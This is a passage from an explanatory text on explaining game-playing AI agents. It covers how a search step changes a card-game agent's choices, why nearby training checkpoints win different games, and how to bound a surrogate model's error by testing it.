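An explanation also has to specify which version of the agent it describes. AlphaDefect can play with its network alone or add a search in difficult fights. For the Defect and the Regent, the search runs only in the two final boss fights, and only at decisions where the network's most likely move has a probability below 90%. The search changed the network's choice at 10.2% of these decisions for the Defect and 11.1% for the Regent.

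The network alone makes all choices outside combat, so an account of how the agent picks cards applies equally well with or without the search, but an account of how it plays the final bosses does not. Even a perfectly faithful decision tree distilled from the network would mispredict the agent's move at about one in ten of the searched decisions. Chen and colleagues tried four times to train the network to make the search's choices itself, but none of the attempts kept the improvement in win rate.

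Another difficulty is that training keeps changing the network. A *checkpoint* is a copy saved at one moment during training. Chen and colleagues compared Defect checkpoints on games with the same random seeds. For two checkpoints fewer than 50 training updates apart, only one of the two won on 14% of the seeds. Among 15 checkpoints from a longer stretch of about 8,000 updates, all with about the same average win rate, some won and others lost on 783 of 1,000 seeds.

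This doesn't mean that the two neighbouring checkpoints disagree about 14% of their decisions. If each won 73% of the time and their results were unrelated, they would have different results on

2 × 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 39%

of seeds. The actual figure is much lower, partly because some seeds are easy for both. Chen and colleagues found that games usually diverge where a network considers two moves almost equally good, often in an early fight. A tiny change in the weights reverses the choice, the next cards and enemies are then different, and the two games have less and less in common. A Defect run has about 800 decisions, and one different decision can be enough to change the result.

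Two checkpoints can follow nearly the same rule and still win different games. A general description, such as "heals when its health is low", may fit both equally well. But an explanation of why the agent won a particular game, or why it chose one of two nearly equal moves, may not fit the next checkpoint at all. When two moves are nearly equal, the most accurate explanation is often that the network scored them almost the same.

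### When a match is good enough

Someone who only wants to know what the agent will do in ordinary games doesn't need to know which of the 4,096 rules it follows, because they all give the same answer in those games. In normal Pong, a surrogate that tracks the ball can almost perfectly predict an agent that tracks the opponent's paddle. Scientists also use simple models that are false in detail but accurate within a known range.

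It is even possible to put a number on this accuracy. Suppose a surrogate makes the same move as the agent in all of n test positions, chosen at random from ordinary play and not used to build the surrogate. If it really disagreed with the agent in a fraction ε of such positions, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when ε is more than about 3/n. With 3,000 test positions, we can therefore be fairly confident that the surrogate is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. (Positions from the same game tend to be similar, so in practice the test should draw on many games.)

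The calculation applies only to positions like those tested. If 5% of future positions come from games against an opponent that stands still, which the test did not include, the surrogate could be wrong in all of them, so the upper limit on its overall error rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%. More testing in ordinary games would not reduce the extra 5 percentage points.

Testing a surrogate in altered situations can extend the range over which it is known to match the agent. Suppose a Pong surrogate still matches the agent when the opponent stands still, when the opponent is invisible and when the ball changes speed. Each of these tests rules out some of the competing rules. Some changes will always remain untested, but people usually have some idea of which ones are likely, so it makes sense to test those first. Game developers, for instance, publish a list of what each update changes.

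Wang and colleagues used such a list to predict how the update that changed 40 cards would affect their agents, before the agents had played any games on it. Almost all the changes concerned the Fool, so they predicted that its agent would do worse and the other five would be unaffected. The Fool's win rate fell by 34 percentage points, while the others changed by less than one point on average. The prediction was easy and didn't require knowing how any of the networks chooses a card. Predicting which cards the Fool's agent would pick after retraining would have been much harder, since that agent still hardly ever takes eight of the twelve cards the update strengthened.
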